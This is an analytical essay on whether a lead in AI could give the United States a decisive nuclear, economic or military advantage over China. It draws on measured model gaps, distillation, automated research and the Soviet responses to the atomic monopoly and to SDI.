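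Pruet and colleagues suggest one way AI could make submarines easier to find. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a steel hull creates, but they need intense cooling, which makes them hard to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. If they found a practical one, a navy could spread many more of these sensors across the ocean. Pruet and colleagues say nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough.

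They also admit that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, and quote experts who disagree completely. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by making better predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories longer.

Even after a century of research, a navy would still have to manufacture sensors and place them in the sea, some of them in waters its rival controls. Pimpale forecasts cheaper engineering, which could ease this problem, but his plan requires several huge programmes to succeed together. The rival would probably notice thousands of new satellites and fleets of underwater drones while they were being built.

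Even with excellent AI, a country seeking a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to research, produce and deploy new systems faster than its rival could respond, and those systems would have to work almost perfectly without a full test. This isn't physically impossible, and faster research makes it more likely. But Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of one to three years would be enough assumes that all three stages speed up, and the evidence so far is mainly about research.

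### Asymmetric strategic stability

Chinese strategists have long worried about a version of this problem that doesn't depend on AI. China kept a small nuclear arsenal for decades, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reports that some Chinese strategists feared an American first strike could destroy it. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* explains why even a limited missile defence alarms them. If a first strike left China with only a handful of missiles, a defence with too few interceptors to stop the whole arsenal might still be able to stop the missiles that remained.

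CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) reports that most Chinese authors think China doesn't need as many weapons as the United States, provided that each country remains vulnerable to the other. This arrangement is called *asymmetric strategic stability*. It requires that the stronger country not undermine the weaker one's ability to retaliate. If it does, the weaker country must improve its forces, and an arms race follows.

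The idea that the stronger side should renounce the ability to find its rival's mobile launchers and submarines is hard to reconcile with claims that AI will give the United States that ability. American planners could object that they are being asked to leave their country vulnerable forever while its rival keeps building up its forces. It is also largely unclear how Washington could prove its restraint, since satellites that look for ships in distress can also look for submar
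ine wakes.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks AI that tracks missiles would hurt China and Russia most, because they rely heavily on mobile launchers (*The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, in SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, 2019). She also expects the country with better AI to become more confident in its estimates of the other's ability to retaliate, which would give it more options and make the other's threats less credible. But she thinks better surveillance might also reassure both sides that no attack was coming.

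Russia and China have been modernising and expanding their arsenals for well over a decade, yet they still appear to believe that an American first strike could disarm them, according to a January 2026 workshop summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. This build-up began long before the recent claims about superintelligence, so those claims can't have started it, but they could give both governments a reason to continue.

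### When the fear is enough

A country that doubts its deterrent may change its forces even if the doubt is unjustified. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the mere impression that a rival can find a country's weapons might undermine deterrence. The country has three obvious responses, each of which makes retaliation more certain but has a drawback.

- **A larger arsenal.** More missiles and submarines mean more survivors, but they may also set off an arms race.
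- **Launch on warning.** The country fires when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Its missiles can't then die in their silos, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.
- **Delegated launch authority.** Leaders allow commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. An attack on the leadership no longer prevents retaliation, but more people can start a war, perhaps because of a broken communications link.

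In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and didn't report an attack. An officer who believed that American AI could destroy the Soviet arsenal within minutes might have felt less able to wait.

Governments might also give AI a larger role in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Horowitz argues that they will take more dangerous risks with AI the less they trust their ability to retaliate. By this logic, the United States has little reason to automate, while North Korea, Pakistan or Russia may be more tempted. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect automated launch to appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. An American advantage in AI could therefore weaken the safeguards on the weapons aimed at the United States.

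A nuclear warning system would have to learn from simulations, because there is no large set of real attacks to train it on. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a new system too much. Later, they may trust it too little and ignore good evidence that an alarm is false. He admits there is hardly any evidence yet of how armed forces will behave, and notes that most commanders dislike giving up control over their weapons.

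Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, find that the United States and China remain secretive about AI's role in the systems that support those decisions. An AI system that warns a president he has four minutes to respond could matter as much as one that launches the missile. Broader talks have made little progress. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that Chinese officials wanted to stabilise political relations before discussing nuclear weapons.

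### What evidence would settle it

Governments could learn a good deal from tests on their own forces. A navy could measure how often new sensors detect its submarines, for how long, and in what weather. An army could send launchers and decoys into the countryside and see how many an AI finds. Governments could also test interceptors against large salvoes with realistic decoys, and have hackers attack copies of a command network.

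Governments would keep most of the results secret. A country that can find enemy submarines wants to hide this so that the enemy doesn't change how it operates them, and a country whose own submarines are easy to find wants to hide that too. Outsiders would therefore see little difference between a failed programme and a secret successful one. Public claims of dominance are also hard to check, because a government that proved it could disarm a rival would show the rival what to fix.

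Even someone with access to all the secrets would have good evidence only about individual parts of an attack, because no exercise can show that simultaneous strikes on every submarine, silo and launcher would work against an enemy doing its best to survive. The effect of AI on research is easier to study in public, and Pruet and colleagues call for large studies of it. If those studies found a tenfold acceleration that extended to building and testing equipment, Fearon's confidence in countermeasures would seem much less justified.

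The United States is still building Columbia-class submarines, which it intends to use for decades. This is indirect evidence that the people with the best information don't expect submarines to become easy to detect soon. But they planned those submarines on the assumption that science would advance at its past pace, which would be wrong if progress suddenly accelerated.

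## Whether an AI lead would last and turn into economic and military power

A country that cannot disarm a nuclear rival might still use an AI lead to outgrow it economically or to win a limited war, in which neither side's survival is at stake. To do either, the country would have to keep its lead, and having better models would have to make it richer or militarily stronger. People who claim that AI will bring dominance often argue that a lead would last but assume that it would produce wealth or military power.

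### How large the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, estimated the gap at about eight months in May 2026, after testing DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

Other measurements compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. The best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so this is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States. But the gap between open and closed models matters to more countries, because once an open model reaches a given level, every government can have that capability, not just China's. In *How Far Behind the Frontier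 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | About 8 months |
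| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

Some reports make the gap sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. These are differences in test scores, which depend heavily on how hard the tests are. On one mathematics competition in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which left little room for a gap. DeepSeek's model scored 44% and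 GPT-5.5 scored 78% on rewriting programs in another programming language.

The measured lead also depends on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's model was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek reported. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some unpublished ones, whose answers are harder for a developer to train on. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but Epoch AI, which belongs to neither, gets a figure similar to CAISI's.

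All these measurements may understate the American lead because they usually compare public release dates. American companies often withhold their best models for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap.

They are also backward-looking. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese models will take to become as good as American ones are now. A government that wants to use its lead needs to know the forward-looking gap, but nobody can measure it until the lead is over. AISI warns, for example, that its result does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models that brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

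### Why the lead is not larger

The leading American AI companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to an IFP figure cited by ChinaTalk. The ratio between the two countries as a whole is lower. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of five. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also starts from a ratio of five but expects China to be only three to six months behind, partly because both countries' chips are divided among many companies and uses.

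Based on how models have improved with more computing power in the past, IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling. It also estimates that distillation from American models lets Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months. The remaining lead of about six and a half months is close to the gap that Epoch AI measures, though IFP had few experiments to check its distillation estimate.

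Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. By this arithmetic, the present advantage in chips would be enough for 12 months if governments and companies stopped distillation entirely and China gained nothing else by following. To reach 24 months through chips alone, American companies would need more than seven doublings, or about 170 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors. That seems very unlikely unless something else, such as AI that does AI research, changes the relationship between chips and progress. Lim (2025), in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*, reported that in March 2025 the think tank CSIS called it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two.

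Distillation is hard to stop because it closely resembles ordinary use, and much of it is legitimate. OpenAI, for example, offers customers tools for making smaller versions of its models (CNAS, 2026). Unauthorised distillation now happens on a very large scale. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (Wildeford and Bearman) cites Anthropic's report of a campaign by three Chinese companies that involved more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. ChinaTalk reports that a single campaign attributed to Alibaba had reached 151 million exchanges by September 2026. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) identifies Chinese academic and industry papers that describe distillation methods.

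American companies now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is the most valuable thing to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But when a model writes software, customers have to be able to see the code it writes and the commands it runs. A Chinese company can check whether the code works, then train on it without seeing the reasoning. This gap in the defences is serious because programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

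Even perfect defences against distillation would leave other ways to catch up. Spies can steal a finished model or the methods used to train it. Researchers spread ideas when they publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends. Sometimes a rival only needs to know that something is possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI notes that several companies followed quickly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Followers also save money by waiting, because suppliers sell the same specialised training data much more cheaply a few months later.

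China's other supposed advantages, in electricity and talent, probably matter less for the models themselves. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that electricity is little use for AI without chips. She also cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

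By late November 2026 the gap seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that new American rules had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and had allegedly led the developer of the GLM models to delay releases. It also reports that the gap might reach nine months. That would be a substantial change in a short time, although nine months is well within the range Epoch AI has seen since 2023.

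### Whether AI research would make the lead compound

So far, AI has advanced at roughly the same speed in the United States and China, with China some months behind. Those who expect a lasting lead think this will change once AI does most AI research.

Suppose that AI triples the speed of research once it reaches a certain level, and that the United States gets there seven months before China. In those seven months, the United States makes 21 months of progress at the old pace, while China makes seven and reaches the level itself. The gap between them has tripled. If research in China then also triples in speed, the gap stops growing. American models remain much further ahead than they were at first, but China still reaches each new level seven months after the United States.

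The lead in time can grow too, but only if the follower gets less out of the same technology. That could happen, because automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. If China's research only doubles in speed, China will be about nine months behind after another seven months, and almost twelve months behind after seven more. This is the most plausible way for a small lead to become a large one, and it depends on chips at least as much as on automating research first. Distillation works against it, because the follower can copy some of the improvements without doing the research.

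RAND describes a broader version of this process, called a *decisive economic advantage*. In it, better AI leads to more use of AI in the economy, which earns money for the research and computing power needed to improve AI further. The leader's advantage keeps growing until followers have almost no way to catch up. AI income and investment are already very unequal between the United States and China. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and the AI Index found that private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States than in China.

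If the lead were already compounding, the gap between the best American and Chinese models should be growing. On Epoch AI's index, the best American model was about seven and a half points ahead of the best Chinese one in April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 Pro was just under eight points ahead of Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the gap could have changed modestly, but not dramatically. American progress sped up a little, from about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to about 13 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. AI assistance might partly explain this, but so might an increase in the number of chips.

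The wider gap of late 2026 fits the compounding argument better, but it also came just after the United States restricted chip rentals and American companies improved their defences against distillation. It is too early to tell these explanations apart. The earlier figures can't rule out compounding, because under that argument the lead should change little until AI can do most of the research. They do show that a large advantage in chips and money was not enough to make the lead compound before then.

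### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) that a country with AGI might come to dominate without attacking anyone. AI and robots could do people's work, and an economy could build more of them much faster than a population can grow. The bigger this automated workforce became, the faster the economy could expand.

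The argument is powerful because growth would keep accelerating, which could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. At a steady 3% a year, a country one year ahead of another on the same path has an economy only 3% larger. If both economies double every year, the leader's is twice as large, and if they double every three months, it is 16 times as large.

A country that produces a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share, would need extraordinary growth to produce 90% of it. Its output would have to grow 27-fold relative to the rest of the world's. If it grew 5% a year and the other countries grew 3%, that would take about 170 years. If it grew 30% a year and the others still grew 3%, it would take about 14 years.

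The usual objection is that physical limits would slow growth. Factories need land, minerals and electricity, and some of these come from other countries, which could refuse to sell or demand a share of the gains. If growth eventually levelled off, a follower on the same path would catch up, unless the leader had used its temporary superiority to stop it. The argument also depends on the country with the best models being able to build robots fastest. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, according to the AI Index. If growth depended more on factories than on models, China might outgrow the others, even with slightly worse AI.

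There is no sign yet of growth on this scale. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* cites an estimate that spending on AI infrastructure added about 1.1 percentage points to American growth in the first half of 2025, more than consumer spending did. That figure measures spending on data centres and equipment, not what anyone produces with them. Such spending can raise a country's growth for a few years even if the investment turns out to be a mistake.

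### Inventing first or spreading widely

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines how earlier technological revolutions changed the balance of power. Ding argues that countries rose mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools and computers, through their whole economies, and that dominating a new industry mattered less.

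Ding's clearest case is the rivalry between Germany and the United States before the First World War. Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of its time. But the United States became the leading economy after American firms in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and the country trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could use them. In the late twentieth century, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding thinks the wider spread of computing through the American economy helps explain why Japan never did.

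On this view, a few months' lead in the best model should matter much less than whether millions of ordinary firms learn to use good ones. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the US and Chinese governments as pursuing opposite strategies. The United States is concentrating on the most capable models, while China emphasises cheap models that are good enough, rapid adoption at home and exports to poorer countries. Chan's testimony to Congress describes the Chinese government's "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and other fields.

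Cheap models could help China a great deal. AISI tested Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cyber tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. A factory owner who needs a task done a million times may care more about that difference than about a model's score on the hardest problems.

But Qian warns that people often mistake Beijing's ambitions for its achievements. Ding himself has argued that China has been better at producing new technology than at getting its firms to adopt it. If he is right, China's plan to spread AI depends on one of its weaknesses.

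Adoption figures don't show who is ahead. The AI Index reports that 88% of organisations now use AI, according to a summary by Fudan University. But a company where a few employees draft emails with a chatbot may count as much as one that has reorganised all its work around AI, so the figure doesn't measure productivity. If AI follows the pattern of the earlier revolutions, the gains will come when firms change how they work, which takes much longer than buying the technology.

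Diffusion could be faster with AI than in the three historical cases on which Ding mainly bases his theory. In all three, people had to learn to use the new machines, whereas AI might help with its own adoption by writing the software firms need or training their staff. The theory also explains how countries pull ahead over decades, so it is little help in assessing a government that needs only a year of military superiority and wouldn't have to wait for the rest of its economy to adopt AI.

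### What AGI would have to do for a state

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is close or already exists, and examines how it would change the balance between the United States and China. It proposes five mechanisms: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and the political effects of the other changes.

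People who claim that AI will bring dominance usually discuss growth and weapons more than influence over information. If people in most countries got their news and advice from one country's AI systems, that country could shape what they heard about a war or a trade dispute. The effect might be weaker than it sounds, because people can stop trusting a system they know a foreign government controls.

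Losing control of the AI would hurt the country that built it, and perhaps everyone else, so being first could leave that country weaker. AGI could also weaken the leading country politically. It might put so many people out of work that the country became divided and distracted, or frighten its allies into looking for protection elsewhere. CNAS therefore recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society, and AI exports that leave other countries free to make their own choices.

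None of the mechanisms works automatically. AGI adds to a country's power only if it does something valuable more cheaply than the alternatives. An AGI that could run a shipyard extremely well would not help much if the yard was short of steel and welders. CNAS thinks turning AGI into power may sometimes be unworkable.

CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first. That advice makes sense only if the second country to get AGI could still catch up. In the same list, CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from getting AGI, so it evidently thinks coming second could still be dangerous.

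### Why a perfect strategist can still lose

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for Perry World House, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that people overestimate what intelligence can achieve in war. An enemy who knows he faces a better strategist can act at random, as in Fearon's example of a general who tosses a coin to choose a route. If a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two mountain passes to guard, an attacker who must commit to one will find it undefended only half the time, however intelligent he is.

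Even the best military plan can be a gamble. In 1940 Germany defeated France by sending its main force through the Ardennes while the best French and British troops moved into the Low Countries. The Allies could have cut that force off if they had understood the plan sooner. Weisiger writes that an AI might have found the same plan, but that it would still have been a gamble. He also expects a military AI to have blind spots at first, and enemies would look hard for them.

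Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple nets, and a weapon that works well soon becomes a target. Armies also lose equipment quickly and have to keep replacing it. If an army loses 10,000 drones a month and its factories make 6,000, it will eventually run out, however good its software is.

Weisiger concludes that AGI would bring real military gains, but that against another advanced army they would be smaller than the boldest predictions. He thinks the pursuit of military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders believe those predictions. His argument is strongest for a war between countries of similar wealth. If one country's economy had outgrown the other's, as Davidson describes, that country could lose many of its gambles and still win by replacing its losses. In that case, whether AI gives a country a decisive military advantage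 depends largely on whether it gives it an economic one.

### From a better model to the front line

Suppose an American company trains a model that is unusually good at recognising landscapes, and the armed forces want drones that can find their way when jamming blocks radio and satellite signals. They could put new software on their existing drones or build a new drone around the model. The months in this table are invented, but the steps are typical.

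| Step | New software, in months | New drone, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the model for use on secret networks | 2 | 2 |
| Adapt it, using data on terrain and enemy jamming | 2 | 6 |
| Test it | 1 | 6 |
| Find the money and sign contracts | 0 | 12 |
| Build it in large numbers | 0 | 12 |
| Train the troops | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 42 |

If China gets an equally good model seven months after the United States and is just as quick at every other step, the United States keeps its seven-month lead on the battlefield. But if China needs only 24 months to turn the model into a new drone and the United States needs 42, China will have its drone 31 months after the American model appears, almost a year before the United States. A lead in models therefore gives little military advantage if the rival is much faster at turning models into weapons. AI could speed up the design, paperwork and some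 of the testing, but building thousands of motors and batteries would be harder to speed up.

Disputes between governments and AI companies could further delay military use of AI. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of Anthropic's AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal recounts that the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk while its Claude model was still supporting American operations in Iran. The episode shows that armed forces already use these models in war and that their access can depend on the outcome of a dispute with a supplier.

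Once the drones reached the front, the enemy would start to adapt. Jamming would no longer work, but nets would, and so would changing the landmarks the drones relied on. The advantage would last until the enemy found a good enough countermeasure, which might take less time than building a similar drone.

Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays, because an attacker needs no factory and can use a new model almost at once. A lead of four to seven months could therefore matter more here than anywhere else. Anthropic's claim that a government could use a new model's military abilities within weeks is most believable for cyberattacks. Weisiger accepts that AI might be much better than people at finding weaknesses in software. But he notes that Russia never managed to disable Ukraine, though it had every reason to use all its cyberweapons. He also notes that AI has no reliable way into systems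 cut off from outside networks. Stuxnet did get into such a system, but leaving a country unable to fight would take far more than damaging one site.

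## How the Soviet Union answered American claims of technological supremacy

How long an AI lead lasts depends partly on what the other side does to end it. Chinese leaders' private discussions of American AI remain secret, but historians can now read many internal Soviet papers from two periods when Moscow faced an American technological lead. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. In 1983, Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. The bomb had already destroyed two cities, while SDI was still an idea, so comparing the two periods helps to distinguish how a rival responds to an existing weapon from how it responds to an announced one.

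### What Americans expected from the bomb

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Three months before its first test, he wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, its future would be "much safer" and world peace much more likely. Advocates of a democratic lead in AI now make nearly the same argument.

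The Department of Energy's official history *First Steps Toward International Control* describes what other leaders hoped to gain from the atomic bomb. Winston Churchill wanted an Anglo-American monopoly that would keep the peace after the war. James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, wanted to use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wondered in July 1945 whether it could help change the character of the Soviet state. But Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's scientific adviser, had warned in 1944 that if the United States and Britain kept the bomb to themselves, the Soviets might make an extraordinary effort to build their own, which could eventually lead to a catastrophic war.

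American estimates of how long the monopoly would last varied widely.

| Who and when | When they expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| Bush and the chemist James Conant, 1944 | 1947 or 1948 |
| Groves, 1945 | About 1965 |
| Industrialists who helped build the bomb plants, 1945 | 1948 to 1955 |
| CIA, 1948 and 1949 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| Actual first test | 29 August 1949 |

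People's forecasts matched the policies they wanted. Groves thought the bomb would bring a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. Bush and Conant expected the United States to lose its monopoly within a few years, and wanted countries to share atomic science under an international body that could inspect any laboratory or factory. The committee advising on the bomb conceded, according to the Department of Energy, that the monopoly would not last long, but still recommended that the United States try to stay ahead.

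The forecasts didn't improve as the test approached. A CIA report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that some CIA analysts repeated that date in September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

Groves also tried to prolong the American lead by controlling the uranium supply, much as Washington now restricts the supply of advanced chips. The United States and Britain set up a $25 million trust to buy ore abroad and made an agreement with Belgium for the rich deposits in the Congo. But uranium was less rare than Groves thought. The Soviet Union obtained much of what it needed from mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, which its army had occupied.

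### Stalin's response to the bomb

Soviet spies had been reporting on the Manhattan Project for years, so Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to him in July 1945. But the Soviet bomb project was still small. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, the State Defense Committee's *On a Special Committee Under the GKO's Auspices* (1945) put Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of a much larger effort. The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that this made it a crash programme.

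The timing suggests that Stalin was responding to the weapon rather than to American claims about it. Secret reports had not convinced him to give the Soviet bomb project the highest priority, but the bombing of Japan did. In an interview for American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway said that Stalin thought the bombing was unnecessary to defeat Japan and saw it as an attempt to intimidate the Soviet Union.

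Stalin also became harder to negotiate with. The Americans hoped he would be more willing to compromise when the foreign ministers met in London that September. Instead, he adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" because he feared that one concession would invite demands for more.

Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. According to a Carnegie Corporation of New York summary of Holloway's work (1995), Washington had no clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions. Stalin expected nuclear threats anyway and acted as though he had already received them. More tactful language about AI may therefore not be enough to reassure China, because a rival that can see a dangerous capability may assume the worst about its owner's intentions.

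In private, Stalin seems to have been less afraid of the bomb than the crash programme suggests. According to the Wilson Center, he told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka in November 1945 that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars. He may have been bluffing, but the Soviets also knew from the physicist Klaus Fuchs how few bombs the United States had: nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. Espionage helped the Soviets catch up and also showed them that they were not yet in mortal danger.

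The spies also saved Soviet engineers much design work. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) ordered work on two types of bomb, matching the two American ones. But the Soviets still had to build reactors and factories in a country devastated by war. The American *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reports that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The first test came 20 months later than the government had planned.

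### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for the international control of atomic energy. An international authority would make sure no country could build a bomb, and the United States would then destroy its own bombs. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Baruch added automatic punishments for violations to the earlier American proposal he was working from. *The Manhattan Project* explains that he also wanted to stop countries from using their Security Council veto to escape those punishments.

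The order of these steps made the plan hard for Moscow to accept. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, then trust the United States to destroy them. It would also have had no veto to stop a body in which America's friends had a majority from punishing it. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries ban the bomb first. That would have required the United States to disarm before it knew whether anyone could check what the Soviets were doing.

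Telegrams between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, show how the Soviets handled the Baruch Plan negotiations. Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes a Soviet scientific adviser's warning that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject inspection altogether. That autumn, Stalin agreed to add a call for permanent international control. But he may never have wanted an agreement. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

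In December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviets could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so it had no chance of adoption. The United States was also inflexible, because it was rapidly demobilising its army and, as the Department of Energy explains, would not give up atomic weapons, its main counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe, without adequate controls.

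In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the Hoover Institution historian Ferguson (2026) compares America's current lead in AI with its former atomic monopoly, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. He notes that the Soviets weren't ready to limit their nuclear forces until they had caught up, but argues that China needs to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to doubt this. A country that is behind may refuse any deal that preserves the leader's advantage and prefer to wait until it has something of its own to give up. China would have more reason to accept an agreement that restrained the United States from the start.

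### Berlin, and the war that Washington did not start

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off land access to the western sectors of Berlin. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not prevent this, the most direct challenge yet to the US position in Europe. Stalin acted before he had a bomb of his own because he wanted to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state. They were already preparing to do so and had just introduced a new currency in their zones of Germany.

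In July, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe. These aircraft could not carry atomic bombs without modifications, but he meant them as a signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. Meanwhile, Western aircraft supplied the city. Soviet forces harassed the airlift but did not try to shoot it down, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

The monopoly may have helped to keep the confrontation within these limits. But Stalin also had other reasons to avoid a major war so soon after the last one, so it is hard to tell how much difference the bomb made. Holloway concludes that it made Soviet leaders more cautious but also less willing to compromise, because they feared looking weak. He thinks it made relations more tense overall. A claim of AI dominance could similarly lead a rival to avoid open conflict but become more obstructive in every other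 respect.

By then the United States was the declining state in the bargaining model, since it could expect to be weaker once the Soviets had bombs too. Some Americans proposed a preventive war. In August 1950, when the American nuclear monopoly was over but the Soviet arsenal was still tiny, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration quickly disowned his speech.

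The United States rejected a preventive war partly because it didn't expect to win quickly. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan approved that December assumed that Soviet troops would overrun Western Europe during the bombing. The Western allies would then have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, as they had in the Second World War. NSC 68, the government's main review of strategy in 1950, added that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

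In the terms used for AI leads, the American atomic monopoly was useful but not decisive, so Truman never had to choose between restraint and an easy victory. Ferguson emphasises Truman's self-restraint and doubts that today's American leaders would show as much, but Truman's example is weak evidence of what a democracy would do with a decisive advantage.

The end of the American atomic monopoly also changed less than one might expect. In September 1949, less than a month after the Soviet test, Moscow told Kim Il Sung not to attack South Korea. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950, but Holloway thinks the communist victory in China mattered more than the Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for its third bomb until the end of December 1949.

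### Reagan's speech and the Soviet response

On 23 March 1983 Reagan proposed a research programme to counter the "awesome Soviet missile threat" by intercepting missiles before they reached American soil. He hoped this would eventually make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He said the work might take decades and that the United States was not seeking military superiority.

When Reagan announced his plan for missile defence in 1983, Soviet leaders immediately accused him of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. American intelligence analysts similarly thought Soviet defences would be much more useful against the few American missiles left after a Soviet first strike than against a full attack. Chinese strategists have the same worry about American interceptors.

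Most writing about SDI has relied on American sources, according to Physics Today. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry, to reconstruct how the Soviet government responded to the program.

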